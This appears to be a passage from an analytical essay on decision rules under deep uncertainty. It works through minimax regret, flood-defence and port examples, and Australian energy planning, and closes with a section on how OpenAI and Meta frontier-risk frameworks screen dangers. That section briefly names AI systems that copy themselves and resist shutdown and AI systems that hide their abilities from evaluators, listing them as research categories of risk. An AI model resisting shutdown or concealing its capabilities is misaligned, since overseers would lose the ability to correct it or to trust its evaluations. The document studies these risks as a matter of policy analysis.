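In the flood table, a person who minimises expected cost would choose Heavy only if the probability of extreme flooding were above a threshold of between 20% and 22.2%, depending on the probabilities of the other two scenarios. A town that keeps extreme flooding on its list, and so builds the heavy wall, does not necessarily believe the probability is that high.

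The costs are again a problem for this reading. Minimax regret ranks Heavy above Medium as long as Medium's cost in an extreme flood exceeds 110. If mild and serious flooding are equally likely, this ranking implies that the probability of an extreme flood is at least 42% when that cost is 111, at least 21% when it is 200, at least 9.9% when it is 400, and at least 1.9% when it is 2,000. The implied minimum changes with the cost even though the engineers use the same list throughout.

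This alone doesn't prove that the list reflects no fixed belief, because all the figures are lower limits. Someone who put the chance of extreme flooding at 50% would also prefer Heavy in all these cases. A better test changes the choice while leaving the scenarios and the costs of the original options unchanged.

Suppose a developer offers to buy the seafront and build houses on it. The sale would earn the town £100 million if flooding is mild, but cost it £200 million if flooding is serious and £500 million if it is extreme. The town would reject the offer, because the sale's largest regret is 440. But the offer still reduces the lowest available cost in the mild future from 0 to −100, which adds 100 to the regret of every other option there. Heavy's largest regret rises from 50 to 150, while Medium's is still 140, so the town now builds the medium defence.

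Before the offer, the choice implied that the probability of extreme flooding was above the break-even figure, and after the offer it implies the opposite. Exact ties aside, no fixed set of probabilities produces both choices, because the expected costs of Heavy and Medium don't depend on what a developer would pay for the land. The list of scenarios stayed the same, so it can't express either implied belief. Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that if an option is the single cheapest in at least one scenario, adding a new option with suitable costs can make minimax regret select the original one. Each of the three flood defences meets that condition, so a lobbyist could add an option that switches the town's choice to any of them, and the implied belief would change with it.

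Implied probabilities also depend on the planner's assumed attitude to risk. The calculations above assume that a regret of 100 is twice as bad as a regret of 50. Anderson and Zachary point out that an expected-utility maximiser minimises the largest cost when risk aversion becomes extreme, because the scenario with that cost then dominates the calculation at any probability above zero. The same reasoning applies to regret. Suppose the harm from a regret of r million pounds is proportional to exp(kr) − 1, and an engineer gives extreme flooding a probability of one in a million and divides the rest equally among the other scenarios. The engineer would build the heavy wall if k were above about 0.147. A person with that value of k considers an even chance of a £50 million regret about as bad as a certain regret of £45 million. This attitude is unusual, but not obviously stranger than believing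 that extreme flooding has one chance in five.

On this interpretation, keeping a scenario on the list commits the planner only to a probability above zero, while dropping it treats the probability as exactly zero. Zero is a much stronger claim than most panels would knowingly make. So a planner who explains minimax regret as extreme caution avoids the as-if charge but is more open to the exclusion charge.

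### The condition that brings probabilities back

The land sale illustrates a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A rule satisfies this condition if its ranking of two options never depends on the costs of any other option. Anderson and Zachary show that, among rules based on regret, only those that use probabilities satisfy the condition.

Their theorem concerns a planner who has at least three options, scores each one using only its regrets, and chooses the one with the lowest score. The score must vary continuously and never fall when a regret rises. One option may become cheaper in some scenario, as the land sale did when flooding was mild. If it was already the cheapest there, the regrets of all the other options in that scenario rise by the same amount. Under independence, the planner's preference between any two of those other options must stay the same. Adding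 the same amount, however large, to both options' regrets in any scenario must therefore leave the order of their scores unchanged.

Few scores have this property. Anderson and Zachary prove that combinations of regrets with equal scores must lie on parallel flat surfaces, so the score depends only on a weighted sum of the regrets. The weights can't be negative, because a higher regret never improves the score. If the planner scales them to add up to 1, they work like probabilities, and choosing the lowest weighted sum is the same as minimising expected cost.

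The theorem shows that a planner who judges options by regret can avoid probabilities or can be sure that rejected options never affect the choice, but can't have both. It doesn't show that users of minimax regret have hidden probabilities, because minimax regret violates independence. A planner could also return to Wald's rule of minimising the largest cost, which satisfies independence and uses no probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover that rule, since it isn't based on regret, but Savage's ladder shows what is wrong with it.

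Some theorists think independence is too strong a requirement. Jörg Stoye has given eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. One of them is a weaker form of independence, under which a new option can't change the choice if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good, unless the planner selects the new one. The land sale can change the height of the wall without violating this axiom, because it is the best option in the mild future and so the town learns of an opportunity it will miss. That might matter to someone who really minds missed opportunities. But I suspect most voters would agree that a council would have a hard time explaining why an offer it rejected changed the height of its wall.

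### Counting everything inside the line alike

Minimax regret ignores every difference in likelihood between the scenarios on a panel's list, even if the panel had perfect reasons for the list. The equal-treatment charge therefore doesn't depend on why anyone dropped a scenario, or on finding probabilities that fit the choice. Dent and colleagues object that each scenario "can only be taken to be either inside or outside" the set, which is also true when a probability threshold defines the set.

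Treating scenarios equally, as minimax regret does, doesn't implicitly give them equal probabilities. Suppose an analyst has three scenarios, one of which is extreme flooding, and splits that one into a spring flood and an autumn flood with identical costs. A planner who gives every scenario the same probability now puts half the total on extreme flooding instead of a third. Minimax regret gives the same answer as before, because it depends only on each option's largest regret, which a duplicate scenario can't change.

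Methods that do count scenarios have a weaker claim to avoid probability judgments. The best known is robust satisficing, which is associated with Robust Decision Making, a set of tools that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. It looks for an option that performs acceptably across as wide a range of plausible futures as possible. Suppose the town accepts any regret up to £40 million. Light and Medium then pass in the mild and serious futures, and Heavy passes in the serious and extreme ones, so each passes in two out of three. If the analyst divides extreme flooding into spring and autumn, Heavy passes in three out of four and wins, but if the analyst divides mild flooding instead, Heavy loses. To compare these ranges of futures, the town needs some measure of how much each future counts, and such a measure behaves like a probability.

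Mogensen and Thorstad find this measure in earlier work that led to the method. In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta defined the robustness of an initial decision as the share of acceptable long-run plans that it keeps open. They noted that this is equivalent to giving every plan the same probability and counting an acceptable result as 1 and any other as 0. Martin Starr's domain criterion of 1966, which Lempert has cited as an inspiration, uses a similar idea. It treats every possible probability distribution over the scenarios as equally probable and selects the option that is best under the largest share of them.

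### The defence of robust satisficing

Mogensen and Thorstad still see some appeal in robust satisficing. Someone who minimises expected cost under a single best guess may choose a policy that would be disastrous under other distributions the evidence allows. Rules for credal sets don't necessarily solve this. The rule they call Liberal, for example, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution, so one eccentric distribution can make an option permissible even if it does badly under all the others. Under rules that guard against the worst distribution, the most pessimistic one has a similar influence.

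For example, suppose a stone wall has a worst expected regret of 40 and an earth bank has one of 41. Under nearly all the admitted distributions, the expected regret of the stone wall is 35 and that of the earth bank is 10. Minimax expected regret still selects the stone wall, because its worst expected regret, at the edge of the set, is lower by 1. Mogensen and Thorstad think a sensible rule should also take the moderate distributions into account.

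But "nearly all" again requires a measure, this time over distributions. If the measure is a second-order probability, the planner can average the distributions into one, as Savage argued, and no longer needs the set. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid this by arguing that a measure is a probability only if exactly one of the things it measures is true or correct. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that when evidence is thin, the correct response is the whole set rather than any single distribution. On that view, the share of distributions that favour the earth bank isn't the probability that the correct distribution favours it, because no single distribution is correct.

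Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this reply will persuade, and they point out that researchers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", as though there were a correct distribution that nobody has found. The reply is also unavailable to anyone who counts scenarios. Exactly one scenario will come about, so a measure of how many scenarios favour an option is hard to distinguish from a probability. The objection that robust satisficing relies on hidden probability judgments therefore succeeds against its most common form, in which analysts count scenarios, but there may be an answer to it in the less common form.

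Their other main criticism concerns regret. They compare each distribution to a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixed policy of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone. If each voter names one favourite, the mixed policy wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the mixed policy and its supporters divide evenly between them, the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each version. Approval voting, in which people vote for every policy they find acceptable, avoids this problem, and robust satisficing resembles approval voting. But the resemblance holds only if "acceptable" has a fixed meaning. If it means having small regret, a new option can make an old one unacceptable, as the land sale did.

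Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute standard. If the town accepts any total cost up to £60 million, Heavy passes in all three scenarios and Light and Medium pass in two, and neither the developer's offer nor dividing the scenarios further changes that order. An absolute standard also fits the ordinary idea of a catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have a regret of about zero, yet people would still call it a catastrophe. The town still has to choose the limit, however, and at £55 million the three defences would tie. Mogensen and Thorstad also admit that other voting methods, which need no threshold, might be better than approval voting.

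### The Bayesian's case and the planner's

A Bayesian would trace all these difficulties to the same cause. People who refuse to state probabilities still have to decide how much attention each future deserves, and a list is a poor way to do that. Dent and colleagues call Bayesian analysis, in principle, "the only scientifically rational approach". They rely on Savage's theorem that, roughly, anyone whose choices satisfy certain reasonable axioms must act as though maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities.

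The theorem is less decisive for infrastructure planning than it sounds. Anderson and Zachary observe that Savage's original version requires infinitely many scenarios, and that many later versions require preferences between lotteries over actions, such as tossing a coin to decide which of two walls to build. A planner may have no such preferences. Even a planner who accepts the axioms learns only that some probabilities must exist, not how to find good ones.

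Dent and colleagues also reject a popular compromise, multiplying each scenario's regrets by a weight before looking for the largest. They find no way to interpret the weights as probabilities, and they say that in the capacity auctions nothing changes until an extreme scenario has so little weight that it drops out. This last claim seems too strong. With the illustrative curves for the 2015 report, halving the weight of the cold winter lowers the recommended capacity from 47.8 GW to about 47.4 GW, while the cold winter still helps determine the answer. But they are right that the weights need as much subjective judgment as probabilities would, and the weights are less useful to the planner because no theory defines what a weight of one half means.

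Planners argue mainly that officials, companies and engineers who would never agree on a probability for hydrogen heating may agree on a list of scenarios that includes it, since each can accept the list for different reasons. Each also knows that the plan protects against the future that worries them most. Planners can add that their own decisions affect the odds. If the operator builds a network for electric heating, more homes will probably install it, so no single probability describes the future the operator faces. This is a fair objection to publishing a single probability, though a Bayesian could give a separate one for each option. It also applies to minimax regret as planners normally use it, because they write the scenarios before choosing the network.

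I would give the planner's argument more weight when the parties disagree about which kind of future will occur than when they disagree about how severe it will be. If nobody can judge whether hydrogen or heat pumps are more likely to prevail, agreeing on a list of futures is an achievement. But if the engineers all know that one winter is ten times rarer than another, a rule that ignores the difference discards information they agree on.

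### Which cutoffs each charge catches

Capping the probability of extreme flooding at 10% is an open probability judgment, so the exclusion charge is true of a credal set but doesn't imply that anyone has hidden a judgment. The as-if charge is also much weaker. With that cap, the least favourable distribution in the set gives extreme flooding 10% and mild flooding 90%, and the engineers have already said that they consider this distribution admissible. Under Good's test, they then need only defend the set. They might respond by adding a minimum probability for serious flooding, which would be an improvement. The equal-treatment charge still applies to credal sets, as it does to reliability thresholds, because a distribution at the edge of the set has the same standing as the best supported one.

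With an entropy neighbourhood, the probability judgment is in the reference model. The objection to excluding scenarios is most serious for those to which that model gives zero probability, since no radius can include them. A ball of fixed radius is also open to the objection that it treats all the distributions inside it alike. The version with a penalty largely avoids this objection, because the penalty increases with distance from the reference model.

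Of the three kinds of cutoff, only expert screening has users who claim to do without probabilities. The as-if charge fails as an account of what the experts believe, because a rejected offer can reverse the implied belief while their list stays the same. The exclusion charge succeeds against only some of their exclusions, and nobody can tell which unless the panel has recorded its reasons. The equal-treatment charge succeeds whatever those reasons were. Even if a panel dropped scenarios solely because they contradicted known facts, minimax regret would still give a one-in-a-million flood on its list as much influence as a flood that everyone expects.

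## Ways of stating the likelihood judgment openly

An analyst who accepts that some judgment about likelihood is unavoidable can state it without supplying a full set of probabilities. The analyst can ask how probable a scenario would have to be to change the decision, attach weights to scenarios or to probability distributions, or require more confidence in a judgment when more is at stake. All of these methods make the judgment visible to opponents, but experts have to provide very different kinds of input for each.

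### Break-even analysis

In break-even analysis, the analyst keeps the doubtful scenario and calculates how probable it must be to change the choice. The analyst then asks whether the evidence supports a probability that high. In the flood-defence table, the break-even probability of extreme flooding is between 20% and 22%, so the engineers would only have to say whether they think the probability is above or below that range. The comparison uses expected cost, so a planner who uses this method gives up minimax regret.

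Lempert, Sriver and Keller (2012) applied the method to the Port of Los Angeles in *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions*. The port's container terminals stand well above the sea and had not flooded in recent decades. The port wanted to know whether to protect them against extreme sea-level rise at their next major upgrade, when protection would be cheapest. If it didn't protect them then, and flooding later became too frequent, it would have to rebuild early and lose the remaining value of the old structure.

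Lempert and colleagues assumed that protecting the underside of a terminal, which carries high-voltage cables 2.8 metres above mean sea level, would add 1% to the cost of the upgrade. They varied five quantities that nobody could predict well: the speed of any abrupt rise in the sea, the year it began, the size of storm surges, the lifetime of the terminal, and how much flooding the port would tolerate. Protection paid for itself in 173 of the 500 combinations they tried. They chose the combinations to cover the whole range, not to match what they expected, so that share is not a probability.

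A computer search then looked for conditions that the favourable cases had in common, and found three. The sea rises early and fast, by roughly 2 metres by 2100, the terminal lasts more than 50 years, and hourly sea levels vary at least 3% more than they do today. Protection paid in 109 of the 113 cases that met all three conditions. If S₁ is the average saving in those 113 cases and S₀ the average in all the others, which is negative, the break-even probability P solves

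P × S₁ + (1 − P) × S₀ = 0.

The answer was about 7%. It is low because the average saving when the conditions held was about 13 times the average loss when they did not.

Lempert and colleagues turned to the climate science only at this point. Two sets of projections put the probability of the sea-level condition at about 14% and 16%. For all three conditions together to have a 7% probability, the other two would need a joint probability of 44 to 50%, or about 67% or more each if they are independent. The port had never kept a terminal for that long, and the storm condition was at the high end of the available evidence. Lempert and colleagues concluded that the port could reasonably decide against protection, even at 1% of the upgrade cost.

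They repeated the calculation for three other facilities, choosing for each a cost at which the port might plausibly consider protection.

| Facility | Assumed cost, share of upgrade | Break-even probability | Probability of the sea-level condition | Needed for the other two conditions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, top | 0.1% | 11% | 14–16% | 69–79% |
| Terminal, underside | 1% | 7% | 14–16% | 44–50% |
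| Berths 206–209 | 5% | 10% | 13–16% | 63–77% |
| Alameda and Harry Bridges Crossing | 25% | 14% | 34–35% | 40–41% |

The port estimated the cost at about 25% for all four. At that price, only the crossing, the lowest of the four, deserved serious consideration. Its conditions were also easier to meet because it needed to last only 30 years. Protection for the other three would have to become 5, 25 or 250 times cheaper.

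A conventional analysis of the terminal's underside, which assigned a probability to almost everything, led to the same advice. But it required Lempert and colleagues to treat the two sets of sea-level projections as equally likely, although they had no information about which was better. In the break-even version they could keep the two sets separate, because 14% and 16% led to the same conclusion.

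The method also separates the parts of the analysis that go out of date at different speeds. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues note in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (2018), a later version of the study, that adding new mechanisms to ice-sheet models can radically change the results. A new model might substantially change the 14% estimate, but the 7% threshold depends on the port's costs and how it uses its terminals, so the port could compare the new estimate with the old threshold.

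The main weakness is that the threshold itself contains a likelihood judgment. Lempert and colleagues weighted every sampled case equally when averaging the savings, and they let the abrupt rise add at most 30 millimetres a year. With a limit of 60, the average saving in the favourable cases would probably have been larger and the break-even probability lower. The ranges therefore still act as a plausibility cutoff, though a much weaker one than under minimax regret, because a single extreme case has little effect on an average.

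### Weights on scenarios

Planners who want to keep regret can use least-worst weighted regret, the compromise that Dent and colleagues reject. They give scenario i a weight w_i and choose the option x that minimises

max over i of w_i R_i(x).

If mild and serious flooding in the flood-defence table each get a weight of 1 and extreme flooding gets a weight of w, Medium's regret of 140 in an extreme flood counts as 140w. Heavy's largest weighted regret is still 50, from the mild future. The choice changes from Medium to Heavy when w rises above 50/140, or about 0.36. A weight of zero has the same effect as removing extreme flooding from the list, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary minimax regret.

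The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) uses weighted regret in its Integrated System Plan for eastern Australia's power system, which it publishes every two years. According to AEMO's *ISP Methodology* (2025), the regulator requires AEMO to rank candidate plans by their average net benefit, using the scenario weights as probabilities, and the chosen plan must have a positive net benefit in the most likely scenario. AEMO may then use weighted regret and its own judgment to prefer another plan, provided it explains the choice fully and the choice reflects how averse consumers are to risk.

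AEMO illustrates the two rankings with seven invented plans and four scenarios. The table shows five of the plans, with net benefits in millions of Australian dollars.

| Plan | A (40%) | B (25%) | C (25%) | D (10%) | Weighted average | Worst weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 328 | 97 | 201 | 184 | 18 |
| 3 | 66 | 333 | 167 | 173 | 169 | 31 |
| 4 | 136 | 368 | 131 | 193 | 198 | 9 |
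| 6 | 107 | 333 | 167 | 184 | 186 | 15 |
| 7 | 126 | 351 | 141 | 194 | 193 | 7 |

Plan 4 has the highest average benefit, and Plan 7 has the smallest worst weighted regret. Comparing the two rankings shows that the more cautious choice, Plan 7, costs about $5 million in average benefit. A break-even calculation suggests that this cost is rather high. If the other three scenarios keep their relative weights, Plan 7 has the higher average only when the probability of Scenario C exceeds about 52%, and AEMO's example puts it at 25%. AEMO's better argument for Plan 7 is that it also has the highest average when a sensitivity test lowers the benefits in Scenario B.

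Plan 7's lead on weighted regret also depends on including two worse plans, 3 and 6. Without them, the best benefit available in Scenario C falls from 167 to 141, Plan 4's worst weighted regret drops to about 3, and Plan 4 wins. Weighting therefore doesn't fix the problem that let a rejected land sale change the height of the sea wall.

### How Australia obtained its weights

AEMO has ranked plans by weighted benefits for several editions, and its *Appendix 6. Cost benefit analysis* (2022) lists the candidates for the 2022 plan in that order. For the 2024 plan, AEMO asked 33 people from industry, government, universities and consumer groups to judge the relative likelihood of three scenarios. AEMO's *2024 ISP Delphi Panel* (2023) describes the anonymous voting. The panellists gave weights and reasons, considered what the others had written, and could revise their weights after each round.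 Step Change, a fast transition to clean energy, received 43%. Progressive Change, a slower one, received 42%, and Green Energy Exports, a very rapid one, received 15%.

That one-point lead mattered because a plan has to show a net benefit in the most likely scenario. Consumer advocates, who made up 31% of the panel, and academics thought Progressive Change more likely, while every other group favoured Step Change. With a few more consumer advocates on the panel, AEMO might have had to test its plan against a different scenario. AEMO had designed the panel with a consumer body, which led more consumer advocates to take part.

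AEMO used a different method for the 2026 plan. Its *2025-26 Inputs, Assumptions and Scenarios* (2025) describes a September 2025 workshop at which 25 energy sector representatives judged the likelihood of 18 parameters underlying the scenarios. AEMO then combined their votes with its own assessment of how much each parameter matters. Two months later, AEMO (2025) announced weights of 46% for Step Change and 27% each for Slower Growth and Accelerated Transition. An expert can probably say more about a single parameter than about an entire future, but an outsider can't reproduce the final weights from the votes alone.

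Weights apply only to scenarios already on the list. AEMO's *Draft 2026 Forecasting Assumptions Update* calls the three scenarios "distinct, plausible and internally consistent", so a plausibility judgment still comes before the weighting. The Centre for Independent Studies (2026), a think tank, complained in March that the plan treats government policy as "essentially infallible and inevitably achieved". If that is right, a future in which governments miss their targets has a weight of zero, however likely the workshop thought it was. AEMO (2026) published the final plan in June and described the chosen path as the least-cost one that also meets government policy through to 2050. The AEMC, which makes the market's rules, then declined to change how the plan handles policy (*Treatment of policies and costs in the ISP*, 2026).

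### Why the weights are not probabilities

The 2024 panellists gave AEMO their views on relative likelihood, and the regulator's required average treats the weights as probabilities. Weighted regret uses the same numbers differently. Suppose the flood engineers put mild and serious flooding at 41% each and extreme flooding at 18%. Medium has the lowest expected cost, at 46.3, compared with 51.8 for Heavy. But Medium's worst weighted regret is 25.2 and Heavy's is 20.5, so weighted regret selects the heavy wall. Heavy does worse than Medium in both the mild and the serious future. Expected cost adds up those two disadvantages, whereas weighted regret counts only the larger.

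Weights that add up to 100% also bring back the problem that the result depends on how scenarios are divided. If the engineers split extreme flooding into a spring flood and an autumn flood at 9% each, Medium's worst weighted regret halves to 12.6 and the town builds the medium defence, even though the flood's total probability and cost haven't changed. Ordinary minimax regret doesn't have this defect. AEMO's three scenarios are broad, and the weight a panel gives each one must depend on how broad it is.

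Dent and colleagues find no way to read the weights as probabilities, and they point out that no choice of weights is sure to reproduce the answer from expected cost. They also can't easily see how to extend the method to repeated decisions over long periods, an objection that matters for a plan that AEMO revises every two years. I think a planner who has obtained probabilities should use them as probabilities and treat weighted regret at most as a warning about a plan's worst case.

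### Weights on distributions

Halpern and Leung attach the weights to probability distributions instead. In their rule, minimax weighted expected regret, every distribution p in the set has a weight w(p) between 0 and 1, and the best supported has a weight of 1. The analyst multiplies each expected regret by the weight of its distribution before looking for the largest, and selects the option x that minimises

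max over p of w(p) Σ p_i R_i(x).

If every weight is 1, this is minimax expected regret.

When new data arrive, the analyst multiplies each distribution's weight by its likelihood, the probability it gave to those data, then rescales the weights so that the largest is again 1. In Halpern and Leung's cupcake example, the robot with no information opens the box and counts. Suppose a passer-by reports that the first 100 of the 1,000 cakes are intact. The chance of that is 90% if one cake is broken and about 35% if ten are, so the weight of the ten-cake hypothesis falls to about 0.39. The worst weighted regret is now about 3,900 for continuing the delivery and 4,999 for counting, so the robot continues.

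The flood table compares gradual weighting with Epstein and Schneider's hard cutoff for dropping a theory. Suppose the engineers have two theories, which put the chance of extreme flooding in a town like theirs at 10% and 40% and leave open how the remaining probability divides between mild and serious flooding. They give the theories equal weights, then learn, one at a time, about comparable towns that had no extreme flood. Each such town multiplies the weight of the 40% theory by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. The fourth column shows Medium's figure if the engineers instead keep the 40% theory at full weight until its likelihood ratio falls below 0.2, and then drop it. Heavy's figure is 45 throughout under both methods, and Light is never the best choice.

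| Towns without an extreme flood | Weight of the 40% theory | Medium, gradual weights | Medium, cutoff at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 62 | 62 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 41.3 | 62 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 27.6 | 62 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 23 | 62 |
| 4 | 0.198 | 23 | 23 |

With the cutoff, Medium's figure stays at 62 for the first three towns and drops to 23 at the fourth. With weights, it declines as the evidence comes in, and the switch to the medium defence happens after one town instead of four.

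For the town that uses weights, the amount of evidence needed also depends on what it could lose. If an extreme flood cost £200 million more behind the weaker defences, this town would switch only after three flood-free towns, because Medium's expected regret under the 40% theory would be 142 instead of 62. The town that uses the cutoff would still switch after the fourth. An unlikely theory with terrible consequences therefore keeps its influence longer under Halpern and Leung's rule, which seems right.

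Their weights also avoid the problem of division, because they don't have to add up to 1. If someone lists the 40% theory twice, each copy has the original's weight, and the largest figure doesn't change. Halpern and Leung's axioms about preferences can also give the rule a foundation, because weighted regret on scenarios is a special case of their rule, in which each distribution makes one scenario certain. In their theory, though, a weight is not the probability of a scenario.

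The main weakness, as with the entropy neighbourhoods, is dependence on data. Halpern and Leung stress that updating by likelihood is appropriate only if the process that generates the observations is stable, and a coast with rising seas may not be. Where the data can't settle the weights, the engineers have to choose them without a rule for deciding whether a poorly supported theory deserves 0.5 or 0.05.

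### Confidence that rises with the stakes

The decision theorist Brian Hill has proposed that the importance of a decision should determine which probability judgments a person relies on. People hold some of these judgments more firmly than others. An engineer may be fairly sure that extreme flooding has a probability below 40%, and think without much conviction that it is below 10%. Hill represents this with nested credal sets, one for each level of confidence. A wider set rules out fewer probabilities, so the engineer can be more confident in it. The decision-maker assesses the stakes, looks up the confidence level they require, and applies a rule for credal sets to the set at that level.

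The following ranges are illustrative, and the last three columns apply minimax expected regret to the flood table.

| Confidence | Probability of extreme flooding | Medium | Heavy | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5–10% | 23 | 47.5 | Medium |
| Medium | 2–25% | 42.5 | 49 | Medium |
| High | 0–40% | 62 | 50 | Heavy |

Under Hill's rule, a town that demands high confidence before spending tens of millions of pounds on a sea wall builds the heavy one. If the same figures were in thousands of pounds and described a barrier around a car park, the stakes would be lower, so the council would accept medium confidence and build the medium barrier. The other rules in this section give the same answer in both cases, because multiplying every cost by the same number doesn't affect them. Hill's rule fits ordinary practice, in which people act on a hunch about small matters and want firmer grounds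 for large ones.

*Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability, and Decision*, a 2017 paper by Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill, applies the idea to climate science. The IPCC often grades a finding twice, once for how likely an outcome is and once for how confident its authors are in that statement. The confidence grade reflects the amount of evidence and how far experts agree. Users can easily see how to use a probability in a decision, but it is less obvious how to use "medium confidence". In Hill's approach, the confidence grade determines which decisions the finding can support.

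The IPCC's 2013 assessment of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, shows how this would work. The IPCC had high confidence that the value was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. It had only medium confidence that a value above 6°C was very unlikely, meaning a probability of at most 10%. A planner who requires only medium confidence can use both statements and cap the probability of more than 6°C at 10%. A planner who requires high confidence can use only the first, which allows a probability of up to 34%, and could easily choose a different sea wall as a result.

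A decision may therefore depend heavily on the findings that experts trust least. Lempert and colleagues graded their sea-level inputs on the same IPCC scale and found that the port's decision depended more on low-confidence estimates than on high-confidence ones.

Hill's proposal lets the decision-maker set the link between stakes and confidence, just as Gärdenfors and Sahlin let the decision-maker set the reliability threshold. A council could decide that the sea wall needs only medium confidence and so choose the cheaper defence. The stakes are also hard to measure. If they depend on the worst possible outcome, someone has to decide which outcomes to consider, and an opponent could raise the required confidence by describing a worse flood. The IPCC's grades don't remove these difficulties. A finding also usually has only one confidence level, so a planner who needs ranges at several levels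 has to fill in the rest.

### What each procedure asks of experts

Break-even analysis requires the least judgment from experts. At the port, they had to judge only whether the probability of a described set of conditions was above or below 7%. An auditor can rerun the cost model with different ranges to see whether the threshold moves. However, the burden grows with the number of options and scenarios. AEMO's example has seven plans and four scenarios, which gives 21 pairs of plans to compare, and the break-even point for each pair depends on three probabilities instead of one.

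Australia's experts have to supply a number for every scenario, which minimax regret was supposed to make unnecessary. In return, the public can see the weights and much of how AEMO obtained them. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) also examines the draft plan in public, as it did in its *Review report* (2026). But an auditor can check whether a weight of 27% is correct only by treating it as a probability, and that check is much less useful for AEMO's weighted regrets than for its average.

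Halpern and Leung's rule requires the experts to write theories precise enough to give the data a probability. Anyone with the same record can then recalculate the weights, so this is the easiest of the four to check where good records exist. Without good records, an auditor has only the starting weights, which have no agreed meaning.

Hill's approach needs the most input, because experts have to give a range at every level of confidence and the decision-maker has to say how much confidence each kind of decision requires. A public body could make its confidence requirements much easier to audit by publishing them before anyone calculates the costs of a particular project. For example, if a council had already said that any project above £10 million needs high confidence, it would find it hard to lower that standard for a sea wall it did not want to pay for.

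## Plausibility cutoffs in AI risk analysis

Several AI developers already publish frameworks for catastrophic risk before they have a particular product to judge. These frameworks list the dangers the developers will test new models for and the safeguards they will require if a model can cause them. California requires large developers to have such a framework, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers much of the same material. All of these documents include some dangers and leave out others, so the people who wrote them have applied a plausibility cutoff.

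The companies use the cutoff to screen risks and do not apply minimax regret afterwards. Staff build tests for each risk that meets the cutoff, and a model that does well enough on those tests needs safeguards before release. The framework requires no tests or safeguards for a risk that falls below the cutoff, however bad the harm would be. This is similar to taking extreme flooding off the town's list before choosing a sea wall.

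### What "plausible" means to OpenAI and Meta

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, which OpenAI defines as "it must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm". It must be measurable. It must also be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could do the same thing with existing tools, such as those of 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

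Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has four similar criteria. To count as plausible, an outcome needs a causal pathway and "one or more simulatable threat scenarios along that pathway". OpenAI credits an earlier Meta framework as one source of its own criteria, so the two companies did not decide independently which dangers deserve attention.

Neither company defines plausibility by likelihood. A causal pathway is a series of steps that could lead to the harm, and a complete pathway may still have only a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Requiring a pathway is close to counting any coherent story as plausible, and it has the same weakness, because someone with enough time can write a pathway to almost any disaster. The other criteria probably exclude more scenarios.

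OpenAI lists measurability as a separate criterion, but Meta makes it part of being plausible. A danger that all of Meta's experts expected would therefore fail Meta's plausibility test if nobody could simulate it. Meta explains that this condition keeps its approach practical and based on evidence, which is a fair reason for a company that has to decide what to test. But a danger's absence from Meta's list does not necessarily mean that Meta thinks it unlikely.

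OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, for dangers that don't meet the five criteria but might later. It includes AI systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown, systems that hide their abilities from evaluators, and help with nuclear weapons. OpenAI says that some of these lack a mature enough threat model, its term for an account of how the harm would happen. Having this list is better than simply including or excluding each danger, because the public can see which dangers might qualify later and roughly why they don't yet.

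Some harms are excluded for reasons unrelated to likelihood. If AI eroded people's trust in the news over twenty years, and society could partly repair the damage, that harm would fail OpenAI's last criterion even if it were certain to happen. Meta acknowledges that serious harms may fall outside its criteria because they unfold gradually or people can partly remedy them, and says it handles them through other processes.

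In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked, saying it did not fit the criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would rely instead on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning with its models, and on monitoring how people use them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that persuasion may need a society-wide response, but denied that this excused OpenAI.

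A year later, OpenAI (2026) returned to the subject in a second framework, published in May to show how it complies with new laws. It kept the first framework as the foundation of its own approach. The new *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "harmful manipulation", including election interference, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and still thinks that monitoring after release may suit many of these risks better than testing beforehand. Its opinion of the danger may hardly have changed, since it wrote the second framework for a different audience with different criteria.

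### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

OpenAI uses the stricter of Betz's two standards to decide which dangers to track, since somebody must show that the harm is possible by identifying a pathway. Once it tracks a danger, it leans towards the other standard and asks whether it can rule out that a model could cause it. In the Frontier Governance Framework, the company says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

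OpenAI presumed the worst about a model called Astra while gathering evidence. On 7 August 2026, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its highest level of cyber capability. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold, so it had been right to presume the worst.

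OpenAI therefore treats a danger that nobody can demonstrate or refute very differently depending on whether it falls within a tracked category. Doubt is a reason for safeguards if it does, and for leaving the danger off the list if it doesn't. OpenAI can defend this by pointing out that it can't test for every catastrophe anyone can imagine, but it still doesn't apply the caution it shows over Astra when choosing categories.

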